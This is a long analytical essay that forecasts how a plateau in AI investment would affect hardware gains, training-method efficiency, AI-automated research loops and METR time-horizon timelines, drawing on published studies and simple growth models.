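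Price-performance could keep improving for longer, because hardware costs ten times as much as electricity, but it also has a limit. At the central estimate, the work an H100 does in five years would take about $14.50 of electricity instead of $3,000. Hardware and electricity for that work originally cost $33,000 in total, so even if the hardware were free, a dollar could buy at most about 2,300 times as much computing as in 2023.

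Nesov's 2,000-fold rise on flat budgets would exceed that limit. The rise starts in 2028, when price-performance would already be about five times its 2023 level, so it would end at nearly five times the limit. Developers could still achieve the full rise if the true limit is near the top of the range, if electricity becomes much cheaper, or if they train using numbers with fewer bits, which takes less energy. Otherwise they would need bigger budgets or a different kind of chip.

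Physical limits leave a lot of room for a different kind of chip to be more energy-efficient. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) assumes that an operation on 8-bit numbers erases about ten bits, which puts the limit at 3 × 10^19 operations per joule. Current chips perform about 10^13, so there is room for roughly six and a half orders of magnitude of improvement, compared with about two for CMOS. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, could in theory go further.

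None of these alternatives is close to replacing CMOS. Splitting Infinity's *Semiconductors will see an end of history (eventually)* calls optical chips, which compute with light, the most promising, and predicts that reversible computing will be much more useful in space than on Earth. Any successor would need years of research and probably new factories before it earned anything, and chip companies would have the most trouble paying for these during a bust.

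## Would researchers keep finding more efficient training methods?

As chips get cheaper, developers can do more arithmetic on a flat budget, and they can also get more out of that arithmetic by using better training methods. In a stall, researchers would keep improving those methods, but more and more slowly, because their experiments take compute and some of the best methods help only in ever larger training runs.

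### How fast methods are improving

80,000 Hours estimates a threefold gain in efficiency each year, but the estimates collected in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* range from a factor of 1.1 a year to a factor of 300. These measure how quickly the compute needed to reach a given ability has been falling, and most cover only pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anson Ho, who wrote the article, guesses that the factor is about ten when later stages are included, with an 80% chance that it is between two and 50.

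To measure progress in training efficiency, researchers need to know how much compute each model took, how capable it is and when it came out. Companies often keep the amount of compute secret, and benchmarks become too easy too quickly to compare models released many years apart. Some researchers pick a level of ability and track how little compute later models needed to reach it. They usually have only a handful of models for each level, and this method has occasionally produced absurd results, such as a 30,000-fold gain in one year.

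Others, including Ho and several colleagues in 2024, fit a statistical model to all the data at once. Ho's team had to assume that every company's methods were equally good at any given time. Parker Whitfill of MIT later argued that this assumption could badly distort the result. Ho accepts that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of his estimate.

Simpler comparisons give less extreme numbers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 but did much better on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. From this and similar models, Ho estimates that training efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates a 3.5-fold improvement a year from the relationship between models' compute and their time horizons.

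The answer also depends on which abilities are measured. In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt cited a threefold yearly gain in training efficiency for predicting text, but guessed 4.5-fold for practical tasks such as software engineering. Reinforcement learning and better data can help a lot with those tasks without making a model better at predicting text. He thought a developer using 2025 methods and only as much training compute as GPT-4 could build a model not much worse than o3, one of OpenAI's best at the time.

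### Better data

Much of what forecasters call algorithmic progress comes from better data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, took a public training recipe (the network's design and training settings) and a public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on different combinations. At 10^19 FLOP, about one two-millionth of what GPT-4 used, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, while better recipes cut it only 3.7-fold. The newest recipe and data together were about 15 times as efficient as the oldest pair, an average improvement of 1.57-fold a year.

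That is a low estimate, partly because some recipes help only large models. Patel and Han also left out AI-written text and material that companies buy from human experts. But better filtering may matter less for large models, because they have enough capacity to learn from good text even when it is mixed with bad.

In a stall, some of these gains would be easier to continue than others. Writing a better filter costs little, but most of the newer collections in the experiment were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection from a fixed archive can't keep producing gains forever. Companies also pay people to write examples and to build practice problems for reinforcement learning. One supplier, Surge AI, has had revenue of over $1 billion. Greenblatt argues that these purchases are more like spending on chips than like research. On a flat budget, companies could still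 add to their data each year, but by a shrinking percentage.

Some efficient methods use up data faster. Mixture-of-experts models save compute by running only a small part of the network for each token (a word or piece of a word). In *Slowdown After 2028*, Nesov cited measurements showing that a model that runs 1/32 of its network at a time needs about six times as much text per active parameter as an ordinary model. He calculated that training such a model on his projected 2028 system would take 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, the public archive of the web, held about 240 trillion before 2023, most of it low in quality. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, and perhaps 15 times with some benefit, but that would barely be enough.

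*Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, a forum post, concludes that AI will improve more slowly than people expect once developers run out of data, which it predicts will happen between 2028 and 2031. AI-written text could postpone that, though Patel and Han did not test how well it replaces new human text.

### Gains that appear only at large scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to trace gains in training efficiency to particular inventions. They started from Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate that language-model training became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

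Researchers built a small Transformer, the kind of network behind today's large language models, and replaced its modern parts with older ones, such as earlier methods for tracking word order and adjusting parameters during training. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to reach the same accuracy. For most parts, the older version needed less than twice as much compute as the modern one.

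The gains also overlapped. The separate estimates, multiplied together, implied that the modern Transformer was 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older kind of network it replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9. Even after the researchers included other studies' estimates for mixture-of-experts designs, better data and better ways of splitting text into tokens, the total gain was only about 76-fold, far short of 22,000.

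Most of the missing gain appeared when they compared networks of different sizes. They trained LSTMs and Transformers with between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and measured how prediction error fell as compute rose. Part of the error is unavoidable, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest fell in proportion to

LSTM: compute^(−0.067)

Transformer: compute^(−0.093)

The Transformer's error falls faster as compute increases, so its advantage grows with scale. By these curves, the factor by which it reduces the compute needed is proportional to C^(1 − 0.067/0.093), or about C^0.28, where C is the LSTM's compute. Each tenfold increase in C multiplies that factor by about 1.9. At 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which the researchers took as the typical scale of notable models in 2023, even an early Transformer would be 352 times as efficient as an LSTM.

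One other change also helped more at larger scales. Following a 2020 analysis, developers had been making their networks too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind researchers corrected this in 2022 with a model called Chinchilla, and Gundlach and colleagues calculated that the correction made training 3.7 times as efficient at 2023 scale. In total, they could reconstruct a 3,360-fold gain, and the estimate they had set out to explain was 6.5 times larger. The switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the reconstructed gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

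These results show that efficiency can appear to rise without new inventions. Suppose nobody had improved on the Transformer, but developers had kept increasing their compute 4.1-fold a year, the historical trend used in the study. Their models would have seemed to become about 48% more efficient each year compared with LSTMs. If compute grew only 1.4-fold a year, the apparent gain would be 10%, and if compute stayed fixed, it would be zero. A forecaster who assumes that methods will keep improving threefold a year during a stall may therefore be counting gains that require bigger training runs.

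A stall could also make some ideas harder to find. A method that helps large models may look useless in a small test, so researchers need a lot of compute to recognise it. They could still run large tests in the biggest data centres built during the boom, but not tests that need much more compute.

However, the study can't show how much of today's progress depends on scale. The researchers ran their final experiments in three days on eight Nvidia V100s, a chip from 2017. Epoch AI criticised an earlier version for extrapolating five orders of magnitude beyond its experiments. In the current version, varying the gap between the two exponents by up to 25% gives a total gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. The study also stops at 2023, before reinforcement learning became a large part of training, and includes no experiments on data. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent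 Algorithms* treats the importance of scale as only weak evidence that past progress is a poor guide to the future.

Ho points out that models had recently improved over a year in which training compute grew little, and he thinks better data explains this more easily than scale does. This suggests that progress could continue during a plateau. But companies were still increasing their research spending that year, so it doesn't show what would happen if research budgets stopped growing too.

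### When research inputs stop growing

The ideas-production function used earlier for chips can also describe training methods:

dA/dt = a × A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the algorithmic multiplier, E is the research input (chiefly researchers' time and compute for experiments), and a is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much discovery speeds up as research input grows. If λ is 0.5, for example, researchers need four times the input to make discoveries twice as fast. This exponent is probably below one, because teams working at the same time often repeat each other's work. As before, β measures how much harder further gains become as methods improve.

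Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate of the multiplier:

g = a × E^λ ÷ A^β

Suppose research inputs grow exponentially at a rate n, as they roughly did during the boom. The growth rate g can stay constant only if E^λ and A^β grow equally fast, which means that λn = βg. Therefore

g = (λ/β) × n

If g starts above this level, A^β grows faster than E^λ and g falls toward that level, while if g starts below, E^λ grows faster and g rises. In the long run, halving the growth rate of research inputs halves the rate of algorithmic progress.

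Now suppose inputs freeze when the multiplier is A₀ and its growth rate is g₀. From then on, a × E^λ stays equal to g₀ × A₀^β, so

dA/dt = g₀ × A₀^β × A^(1−β)

Moving the powers of A to one side and integrating gives

A^β = A₀^β × (1 + βg₀t)

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + βg₀t)^(1/β)

The growth rate after t years is g₀ ÷ (1 + βg₀t). It falls to half its original level after 1/(βg₀) years and keeps falling, but never reaches zero.

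If methods were improving threefold a year before the freeze, g₀ is ln 3, or about 1.10. With β at 0.5, the multiplier after ten years has grown by

(1 + 0.5 × 1.10 × 10)^2 ≈ 42

The growth rate of training efficiency halves after 1.8 years, and by the end of the decade methods are improving by 18% a year. On the old trend, efficiency would have grown 59,000-fold over the decade.

A commenter on Nesov's essay similarly guessed, with low confidence, that if companies paused all hiring and growth in compute, the rate of algorithmic progress would halve in two or three years. The commenter expected companies to learn to use their existing staff and computers better once they stopped expanding so quickly. The equation doesn't include this effect, which may be why it gives a slightly shorter time. The commenter was probably Greenblatt, whose Redwood Research article gives the same lag between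 a slowdown in compute and a slowdown in AI progress, and refers to a discussion of it elsewhere.

A complete freeze in research inputs is also a harsher assumption than a plateau in spending, because a flat budget buys more compute each year. If research inputs grow 40% a year, and λ and β are both 0.5, the multiplier rises about 230-fold in ten years. Its growth rate halves in three and a half years, and after ten years methods are still improving by 47% a year. If research on chips doesn't increase either, yearly hardware gains fall from 40% to 22% over the decade, as calculated earlier, and the multiplier rises about 160-fold.

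Whitfill and colleagues assume that algorithmic progress settles at its new rate immediately instead of slowing gradually. That is reasonable during the boom, when compute grows so fast that the adjustment takes only months, but in a plateau it takes years. If algorithmic progress fell to 40% a year immediately, methods would improve only 29-fold in ten years, about an eighth of the gain calculated here.

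### How much depends on β

The β of 0.5 is an assumption. If research inputs and training efficiency both tripled each year during the boom, λ/β was about 1. That is consistent with λ and β both being 0.5, but equally with both being 0.25 or both being 1. Epoch AI reports that published estimates of this ratio, which researchers call the returns to software research, fall on both sides of 1.

Greenblatt's guess provides a rough check on λ. If progress had settled at its long-run rate before a freeze, then βg₀ equals λn, and the growth rate halves after 1/(λn) years. If inputs had been tripling each year, a halving time of two to three years implies that λ is between 0.3 and 0.45. But his guess is only an expert's judgement. Nobody can measure λ and β separately while research inputs keep growing at a steady rate, so a stall might be the first good chance to do so.

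The table shows how the result changes with the rate of progress before the stall. It uses the β that fits each rate, assuming that research inputs had been tripling each year and that λ is 0.5.

| Yearly gain before the stall | β | Ten-year gain on the old trend | Ten-year gain with inputs frozen | Ten-year gain with inputs growing 40% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57 times | 1.2 | 91-fold | 5-fold | 9-fold |
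| 3 times | 0.5 | 59,000-fold | 42-fold | 230-fold |
| 10 times | 0.24 | 10 billion-fold | 2,500-fold | 92,000-fold |

The lowest rate comes from the small models that Patel and Han trained, and it may be too low because small models miss gains that appear only at large scale. The highest rate is Ho's guess, which may be too high because some of the gains it includes might disappear if compute stopped growing. A decade of research in a plateau would produce less than three years' worth of threefold annual growth at the lowest rate, but more than ten years' worth at the highest, even though progress would have slowed a lot.

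### Researchers after a bust

A bust would also affect how many people work on AI. Whitfill and colleagues assume in their main model that compute limits research and people do not. They also offer a version that replaces the research input with

E^(1−α) × L^α

where E is now only the compute for experiments, L is the number of researchers and α measures how much people matter. If α and λ are both 0.5, losing three-quarters of the researchers slows discovery by about 29%. Losing three-quarters of both people and compute halves it. In that case, if inputs then stay frozen, methods improve 14-fold in ten years instead of 42-fold.

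Compute need not fall that far, because companies would still own the chips they bought during the boom. They could also afford to keep many of their researchers. If OpenAI's 3,000 employees in 2025 cost an average of $1 million a year each, the total would be $3 billion a year, less than 2% of what the company has committed to spend on computing each year. OpenAI would therefore save far more by cancelling chip orders than by firing people. But AI companies pay their staff partly in shares, so after a crash some of the best might leave for other industries.

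The equation treats all researchers as equal, but progress may depend heavily on a few of them. A company could dismiss hundreds of people who adapt models for customers and still make most of the same discoveries, while the loss of one outstanding team could prevent it from ever finishing its most promising project. Researchers who moved to universities would have much less compute but could still do useful work, as Gundlach and colleagues did with eight old chips.

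The supply of new researchers would probably shrink as well. Fewer American students chose computer science after the dot-com bust, and their numbers took years to recover. This wouldn't matter much in a short bust, but in a long one, experienced people would retire or forget skills they no longer used, and fewer students would be ready to replace them.

Researchers who moved to universities would also publish more. Leading AI companies keep many of their methods secret, so rivals spend compute rediscovering them. If a bust ended some of that secrecy, the same research budget would produce more new results. In 2025, for example, DeepSeek published its method for training models to reason, and other groups soon improved on it. But this would mostly help weaker developers catch up, which is a one-time gain.

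Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that better methods have also made experiments and training runs more efficient, so researchers can do more with the same chips. If every gain in A cut the compute each experiment needs by the same factor, A × E would replace E in the equation and β would fall to β − λ. With β and λ both at 0.5, progress would not slow, even with compute frozen.

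That is too optimistic for two reasons. Estimates of β based on past growth in raw compute already include the effect of cheaper experiments, so adding that effect separately would count it twice. Some ideas also need tests on models close in size to the largest ones, though a plateau would at least stop those tests from getting more expensive every year, because the largest models would grow more slowly. The next section considers whether AI systems could replace some of the missing researchers.

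### Does scarcity make research more efficient?

Some people expect a shortage of compute to speed up the search for efficient methods, because researchers who can't buy more will have to make better use of what they have. One reason to agree is that, as Patel and Han note, much research on model recipes has gone into making larger training runs possible, for instance by keeping huge networks stable and fitting them into memory. If training runs grew more slowly, the people who solve these problems could work on efficiency instead.

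It is less clear how long those gains would last. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a sceptical essay, puts one part of the progress at only about 30% a year and treats separately the work of tuning methods for particular chips and model sizes. Engineers constantly do this tuning because the equipment keeps changing, but each setup can become only so efficient. In a stall, new equipment would arrive more slowly, so engineers would have time to optimise each setup fully and would then have less left to improve.

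DeepSeek seems to be the best test of whether scarcity helps researchers find efficient methods faster. American export controls restricted its access to the best chips, yet its V3 model cost only about a seventh as much to train as GPT-4 had roughly two years earlier. But costs were falling quickly for everyone. If methods improve threefold a year and a dollar buys 40% more computing each year, an equally good model should cost about an eighteenth as much after two years. V3 was better than GPT-4, so DeepSeek's saving for a model of equal quality was more than sevenfold, but its cost doesn't clearly show that it beat the trend.

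DeepSeek also worked during a boom, so it could learn from research that richer companies had paid for. V3's reported cost leaves out the experiments before the final training run. In a worldwide stall, every developer would be short of compute, and DeepSeek's success gives little evidence about how fast they could improve without richer rivals to learn from.

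## Could AI systems carry on the research themselves?

If companies could no longer increase their research budgets, they might still do more research by handing it to AI systems. Better methods would let the same chips run more of these systems, or smarter ones, which would then find still better methods. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls the end point recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Anthropic expects current trends to lead there "given enough compute", but companies would be short of compute in a stall.

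### How the loop works

Suppose a company has enough chips to run 10,000 AI researchers and never buys more chips. In a year, these researchers find methods that let an equally good AI run on half the computing power, so the same chips can now run 20,000 of them. If each doubling of efficiency takes exactly twice as much work as the last, each one takes a year and progress stays steady. If each takes 1.8 times as much work, the next doubling takes 10.8 months and the one after that takes 9.7, so progress speeds up. If each takes 2.4 times as much, those two doublings take 14.4 and 17.3 months, and progress slows down.

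So the loop sustains itself if each doubling of research effort yields more than one doubling of efficiency. In the ideas-production function, the algorithmic multiplier A grows at the rate g = a × E^λ ÷ A^β. Suppose people and chips stay fixed, but research input rises as methods improve, so that E = E₀ × A^s. If AI does all the research and doubling its efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, s is 1. If AI does only part of the work, s is smaller. The growth rate becomes

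g = a × E₀^λ × A^(λs − β)

This rises as methods improve if (λ/β) × s is greater than 1. Call that product q, the strength of the loop. If methods are improving at a rate g₀ when people and chips stop growing, then after t years

A(t) = A₀ × (1 + β(1 − q)g₀t)^(1/(β(1 − q)))

The table starts from a threefold yearly gain and a β of 0.5, as in the previous section's main example.

| Strength of the loop | Gain after five years | Gain after ten years | Yearly gain by then |
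|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (AI adds nothing as it improves) | 14-fold | 42-fold | 1.2 times |
| 0.6 | 41-fold | 330-fold | 1.4 times |
| 0.8 | 80-fold | 1,700-fold | 1.7 times |
| 1 | 240-fold | 59,000-fold | 3 times |
| 1.2 | 2,900-fold | infinite after nine years | |

Nothing real becomes infinite, so something would have to weaken the loop in the last row before that point. AI researchers might run out of possible improvements, for example, or get stuck on a part of the work they couldn't speed up.

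A weaker loop would still help a lot. At a strength of 0.8, methods improve about 40 times as much in ten years as they would with no loop. A plateau also makes the test easier, because chips keep getting cheaper. If research inputs grow at a rate n, methods eventually improve at the rate

g = (λ/β) × n ÷ (1 − q)

If λ/β is 1 and inputs grow 40% a year, a loop of strength 0.6 would produce a 2.3-fold gain each year, compared with 1.4-fold without the loop. A strength of about 0.7 would sustain the boom's threefold annual gain indefinitely. If inputs grew only 20% a year, sustaining that gain would take a strength of about 0.83.

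### How much of the research AI does now

Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervised. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based these figures on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard way to measure this and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky.

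The share of work that AI leads is a poor guide to how much faster research goes. If AI did a quarter of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by only a third. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude produces so much code that human review has already become the bottleneck at Anthropic. METR found that benchmark scores at the company had been rising 1.9 times as fast. That is a better measure of pace, but it doesn't show what would happen if Anthropic stopped adding chips and people.

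OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 workdays of AI labour for every human workday. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents and is weak evidence of how many researchers they could replace. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours, and high-level planning made up very little of the agents' work.

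OpenAI's researchers were running more experiments each than at any time since tracking began in January 2025. But the company's computing power had also grown a lot, so the increase can't all be due to AI.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, tested whether agents can handle a whole project. The team worked with the researchers behind two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and additional computing for experiments. The agents did all the engineering without help. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers, gave them two and one out of six, and rejected both.

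The agents suggested much the same research directions as the human authors had taken, but dismissed these ideas after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. When AI reviewers criticised their drafts, they added caveats instead of changing the research. A different model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions.

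Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models, which may do better. But both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent, so a lack of money for AI labour did not hold them back. If an agent can't tell when a project has failed, running a thousand copies of it would mostly produce more failed projects.

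### Is the loop strong enough?

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to estimate how close AI research is to the threshold. They measured AI's abilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. They assumed that research inputs and training efficiency had both been tripling each year, so about 15% more research effort should eventually raise training efficiency by about 15%. On past trends, a gain of that size raises a model's score by about one point. The loop can therefore sustain itself only if one extra point makes research at least 15% more productive.

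Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is roughly 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made programmers any faster. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers said Claude made them four times as productive, or about 9% more productive per point. Dividing 9 by 15 gives a loop strength of about 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and if the true gain per point were half as large, the strength would be 0.3. At that strength, in a plateau with research inputs growing 40% a year, methods would improve 1.6-fold a year in the long run.

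But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from doing little useful research to doing a lot, so the most recent models may add more per point. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining loop soon.

A newer estimate is slightly more favourable. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that AI must quickly get better at doing more research per chip on the tasks it can already handle, while also quickly learning to handle more tasks. With efficiency gains alone, AI would finish its share of the work quickly, but progress would still be limited by how fast people could do the rest. If AI only learned new tasks, the company would have to spread the same chips over more work.

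Tadepalli measures efficiency as the research output of each chip on a fixed set of tasks, and estimates that it grows about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff grows about 2.4-fold. The ratio of the logarithms of these two growth rates is 1.07, just above the threshold. Other researchers' estimates of the returns to software research range from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models.

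The range of tasks is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its research into 378 kinds of task but published only totals, so Tadepalli used METR's time horizons instead. He calculated that each doubling of the time horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. On that basis, AI is learning new tasks at 3.45 times the required rate.

Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, which varied each input across the range of published evidence. He warns that the 49% figure is not the probability of a self-sustaining loop, because the data are too poor to estimate it. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

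The 3.45 figure is probably too optimistic, because it rests on the assumption that AI can do any research task shorter than a certain length. Kirgis and colleagues' agents failed mainly because of poor judgement, which a longer time horizon may not fix. The efficiency estimate also includes only staff as a research input. If total research inputs had been tripling each year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, the estimate would fall from 1.07 to 0.84. Tadepalli also leaves out limits on the compute available for experiments and training.

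### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

An AI company with a fixed stock of chips could end up with a million AI systems doing research, all waiting to test their ideas on the same machines. Optimists expect them to choose experiments more carefully and learn more from each one. If a test at a thousandth of full size predicts the full result, a company can run a thousand small tests with the computing power needed for one full-size test. Sceptics reply that more thinking can't replace eventually testing an idea at full size.

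In economics, the elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. If it is above 1 for labour and compute, enough AI labour can make up for a shortage of compute. If it is below 1, extra researchers help less and less, until the compute available for experiments limits progress.

If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1, each input counts for a fixed share of research. If compute for experiments counts for half, doubling the number of AI researchers raises research effort by only 41%, and the feedback loop is half as strong. That would reduce even the 1.89 estimate for language models to 0.95.

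*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates the elasticity of substitution between compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The estimate is based on how the companies' mix of the two changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages. For every 1% fall in the relative price of compute, companies used about 2.6% more of it per employee. That gives an elasticity of 2.58, so compute and staff substitute for each other easily.

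They then replaced raw compute with the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. The elasticity fell to −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, more researchers don't help at all unless they can also run more experiments.

The two results conflict because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. A unit of compute became cheaper relative to a researcher, while a nearly full-sized experiment became more expensive. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute, which looks like switching to the input that was getting cheaper if you measure it in units of compute, but like sticking with the one that was getting more expensive if you measure it in experiments.

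Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and their staff figures included people who didn't do research. They also had to assume, from a report about OpenAI in 2024, that research compute was always a third of training compute. But Cunningham and colleagues cite Epoch AI's finding that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and experiments took the rest. Because Whitfill and Wu fixed the ratio, the number of full-sized experiments never changes in their data, so the second estimate could be badly wrong.

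The data also come from years when companies were giving each researcher more compute. AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would each have less compute as their number grew, and no company has yet shown how well research works under those conditions.

An experiment by METR, which Cunningham and colleagues describe, suggests that AI agents working without people run out of ideas quickly. Agents trying to speed up the training of a small language model found improvements cheaply at first, but made little further progress after spending a few thousand dollars. People cost about $2,500 per 1% speedup, but could keep finding improvements for longer. However, METR's cost curve for agents came from a single run, and a better model might not get stuck so soon.

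The loop could also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient. Training as a whole becomes only about twice as efficient, because the other process still uses as much compute as before. Progress would speed up briefly, then slow again until AI could improve the second process too.

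Methods that help only in very large training runs would be little use without more compute, even if AI researchers kept inventing them. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that people may have found so many such methods because they expected compute to keep growing. AI researchers told to get the most out of a fixed stock of chips might find methods suited to smaller runs.

### Before and after the threshold

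If the loop is already strong enough to sustain itself when investment stops growing, a plateau would hardly delay AI research, because companies could keep speeding it up with the chips they had. But AI might improve fastest at tasks whose results a computer can check, which are also the most useful tasks for finding more efficient methods. Cunningham and colleagues think this narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. Narrow acceleration would not be enough for human-level AI unless the gains carried over to ordinary office work.

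If the stall came before AI crossed the threshold, progress would stay on the slower path, though AI could still cross it later. In the plateau described in the previous section, methods improve about 230-fold in ten years. If each dollar also buys 40% more computing every year, effective compute grows about 6,600-fold over the decade. On the trend Cunningham and colleagues use, that would add about 57 points to the Epoch index, more than three times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8. Such improved models would probably be more useful for research, so the feedback loop could grow stronger during the stall.

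According to The Decoder, Anthropic thinks shortages of energy or chips are unlikely to stall the current trend, because progress shows no sign of flattening so far. However, this is weak evidence about a stall, because investment was still growing rapidly. Part of today's acceleration comes from a financial loop in which better models attract more customers and investors, whose money pays for more chips. A stall would break that loop, and AI research would have to sustain itself without it. If AI researchers then made models much more useful, revenue might rise enough to restart the loop.

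In a bust, companies would also have to decide how much AI research they could afford. By mid-August, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. The top tenth used more than $7,000 a day, or about $1.75 million a year. Those prices overstate what OpenAI itself pays, and the gap would widen in a bust, because running AI researchers on chips that customers no longer needed would cost little more than electricity.

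A company short of cash might prefer to rent those chips out or sell them. It would have to divide any it kept for research between running AI researchers and testing their ideas. In the previous section's example, losing three-quarters of all research inputs halved the rate of discovery. A cut like that would make every gain in the table take twice as long, even if the loop were strong enough to sustain itself.

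## How many years would a stall add?

If budgets stayed flat, training compute would grow by a factor of about 1.4 a year instead of 3.55, and methods would improve more slowly too. Turning those rates into dates requires an estimate of how much more AI systems can do with more effective compute. Whitfill and colleagues built a simple model of this in November 2025, using METR's time horizon as the measure of ability. With newer measurements, their method implies that a stall beginning in spring 2026 would have delayed AI that can do year-long software tasks by about six years, while one beginning in 2029 might not delay it at all.

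### From compute to time horizons

The model rests on two past trends, which Whitfill and colleagues call stylised facts. One is that time horizons grew at a constant rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models' 50% time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3.

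Developers' research compute, for training and experiments together, also grew at a constant rate. Whitfill and colleagues estimated OpenAI's spending from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data. They then converted dollars to FLOP, which took some guesswork about which chips OpenAI had used and what it had paid for them.

They then assumed that a model's time horizon, Y, depends only on its effective compute, which is training compute C times the algorithmic multiplier A. On a logarithmic scale,

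growth of Y = γ × (growth of C + growth of A)

where γ is roughly the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%. In the ideas-production function from the section on training methods, A eventually grows λ/β times as fast as the compute for experiments. If training and experiments keep the same shares of research compute, then

growth of Y = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

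Since time horizons and compute had both grown at constant rates, γ must have been constant too. The time horizon is then proportional to effective compute raised to the power γ, and halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the time horizon. A forecaster needs only the ratio of the two past growth rates, not the separate values of γ, λ and β.

The past trends can't prove that compute caused the longer horizons, since any two quantities that grow exponentially will fit an equation like this one. Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked at two families of open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models within a family use nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute, so A stays fixed while C changes. If the theory is right, plotting time horizon against compute on logarithmic scales should give a straight line for each family, and the two lines should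 have the same slope.

They had 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of compute. They estimated most of the time horizons from other benchmarks, but also tested the Llama models on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does. After they gave each combination of family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variation (R² = 0.906).

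The line flattened slightly for the largest models. Meta had trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the bigger models had less text per parameter. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error, which raised R² to 0.949. The slope, γ, was about 0.45, so ten times as much effective compute makes the time horizon about 2.8 times as long. They considered the result broadly consistent with the theory but not decisive, because it came from only two model families and some of the flattening remained.

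### The forecast and its assumptions

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending plans, which the news site The Information reported in 2025. Under those plans, compute grows at about the historical rate until roughly 2028 and more slowly after that. In the model, AI then completes one-month tasks at a 50% success rate in 2033, instead of 2029 under the old trend. At an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

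These delays come from a milder slowdown than a plateau, because OpenAI planned to keep increasing its spending. The model also assumes that the amount of computing a dollar buys keeps growing at its 2018–2025 rate. If a stall slowed chip improvement, as seems likely, the delays would be longer.

An appendix adds human researchers to the model. If companies keep hiring at the old rate while compute growth halves, the growth of time horizons falls by about 45% instead of 50%. The difference is small because staff had been growing only 1.6-fold a year, much more slowly than compute. If hiring slows along with compute, the original result holds.

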